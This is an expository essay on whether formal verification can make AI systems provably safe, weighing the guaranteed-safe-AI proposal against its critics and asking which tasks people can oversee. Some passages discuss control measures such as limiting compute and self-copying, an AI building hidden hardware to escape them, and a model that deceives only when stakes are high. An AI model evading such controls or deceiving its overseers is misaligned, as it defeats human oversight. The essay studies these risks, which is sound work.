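- Airplanes land safely. This also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound airplanes, and the absence of other airplanes that aren't using the system.

McCarthy compares this to the difference between commanding someone to do something and getting them to do it. With a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes, one could try to prove that the first requirement leads to the second, and the proof would be as reliable as the theory.

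### The proposal to prove AI systems safe

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something similar for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. At McCarthy's airport, the world model would cover the sensors, the radios and the pilots, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme.

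Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs won't protect people from the AI dangers that matter most, at least in the near term. The paper begins with the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

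Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, which would be a valuable improvement but very far from a guarantee of success.

Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is to ensure that a DNA synthesizer never produces anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of an unknown virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. A Google team spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that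 rate, a map of the whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

Even with a perfect model, a buyer would have to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson points out that this means inspecting its circuits for defects and hidden changes. Checking a chatbot is even harder, because a user on the internet can't tell which system is answering.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, agrees about biology and thinks the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in the field. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to build verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. One objection is that developers who limited themselves to such tools couldn't compete commercially with those who built generally capable AI.

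**Dickson's critics say the real proposals are narrower.** A commenter on the post objects that nobody needs to simulate a human body to stop a machine from making certain known pathogens. The proposals also include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. This is a good reply, because engineers could specify these properties fairly precisely. But Dickson is still partly right, since a machine that rejects every listed sequence may still make a harmful one that isn't listed.

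Dickson also writes as though supporters want to prove zero risk, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe quantitative guarantees, which could mean a proof that the chance of harm stays below some small number. Such a bound is easier to defend than certainty, but it is calculated within the world model. If the model leaves out a way harm could occur, the calculated risk is too low.

Omohundro answers the complaint about complexity by saying that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He adds that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. Another commenter replies that knowing these laws is of limited use. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the kinds of ice that form under pressure. Scientists learn such things by experiment and then build approximate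 models that fit the results, so a proof about anything complicated would depend on those models.

A further comment in that discussion separates two claims about a program that sound alike:

| Claim | What a proof has to cover |
| --- | --- |
| No input can make the program misbehave | The program and all its possible inputs |
| The program never damages another system | Everything the program might affect, including faults nobody has found |

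The commenter thinks extensions of current methods could achieve the first, and illustrates the difficulty of the second with a database server. Suppose an old version of the server has an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests can trigger. Proving that a program never triggers it would require a description of the server and of every other system on the internet that the program might contact. Living things would be even harder to describe, because nobody has their source code.

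Omohundro's own plans depend mainly on the first kind of claim. They call for proving that attackers can't break into important software and hardware, then using the protected hardware to control how much computing power an AI system gets and whether it can copy itself. When a reader objected that a hostile AI could build its own equipment out of sight, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. The plan for lasting safety requires every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and Omohundro expects the greatest risk in the years before that exists. Governments and companies would have to create that infrastructure and get every system onto it, which a proof can't do.

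Tegmark would make quantitative safety bounds a legal requirement for artificial general intelligence, and in the talk *Provably Safe AI* compares this to the rule that companies can't sell drugs without such bounds. As a small demonstration, Tegmark's group trained a neural network to add numbers, extracted the algorithm it had learned as Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The drug comparison supports formal verification less than it seems to, because drug companies get their figures from trials on patients rather than deducing them from a model of the human body.

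Events since 2024 have settled one part of this dispute. Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of someone with a PhD by 2026, and they have gone well past that. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but thought the hard part was modelling and specification, where human-level AI would not be disruptive. The verified libraries and the Signal proofs roughly fit both views, because verification now takes far less effort, but the large successes came where a written standard or a processor model already existed. AI systems have not produced a comparable proof about a human body or a society.

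### Which other tasks resemble mathematics

Mathematics is the best test so far of whether people can oversee work beyond their own ability, and the results are mixed. Checking a superhuman proof is mostly a matter of computing power. Checking that it proves the right thing still takes judgement, and people manage it under favourable conditions:

- **The claim is short.** A person can read all of it and think about each part.
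- **The definitions are shared.** Many people already use them and agree about what they mean.
- **Experts notice errors.** Bloom recognized within hours that Aristotle had solved the easier version of Erdős problem 124.
- **Mistakes can wait.** A misstated theorem does little damage while people argue about it.

Other tasks vary widely in how well they meet these conditions. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for travelling uphill and downhill.

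| Task | Short claim? | Shared definitions? | Who would notice a wrong claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prove Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Yes | Any mathematician who reads Lean |
| Show that a program never corrupts memory | Yes, apart from the model of the processor | Yes | Security engineers |
| Calculate the railway's payroll | No | Mostly, in the pay rules | The staff, after payday |
| Run an airport safely | Yes, apart from the model of pilots and airplanes | Mostly | Controllers and pilots, perhaps too late |
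| Recommend an economic policy | No | No | Possibly nobody, for years |

Even mathematics can lose these advantages. If an AI system develops a new theory with its own definitions, no community has used them and no expert has an intuition for which theorems are plausible. The people who caught the weak first version of the Yang–Mills theorem included a co-author of the official problem, but nobody would know a newly invented AI theory that well.

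Some tasks need no proof because people can check the result by looking at it. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the examples of neural networks that play chess and tell cats from dogs. Nobody can explain how the millions of numbers in a chess network produce a good move, but everyone can see who won the game. De Millo and colleagues made the same point about SYNCHEM, a program for synthesizing organic chemicals, which works if it makes the chemical. Engineers used the Reverse Cuthill–McKee numerical method for years before anyone could prove it better than the ordinary version, because it did better in every trial.

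Formal proof is most useful when people can state exactly what they want but can't confirm they got it just by observing results. For example, a proof can show that a program is safe on every input, which testing can't. The hardest tasks to oversee are those where people can neither state the goal precisely nor recognize success soon enough.

If a government follows an AI system's economic advice and unemployment rises, economists may argue for a decade about whether the advice was bad or the alternative would have been worse. Lean could still check parts of the work, such as a proof that a tax change raises a certain amount of money under a given model of how people respond. People would still have to judge whether to use that model and whether to care about revenue rather than, say, inequality.

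Much AI safety research has the same problem. Suppose an AI system proposes a training method and claims that it makes other AI systems honest. Honesty has no accepted formal definition to prove this against, and a model that deceives people only when the stakes are high could pass years of tests. If the same AI system also supplied a definition, a valid proof would show that the method satisfies it, but people would still have to decide whether the definition describes honesty.
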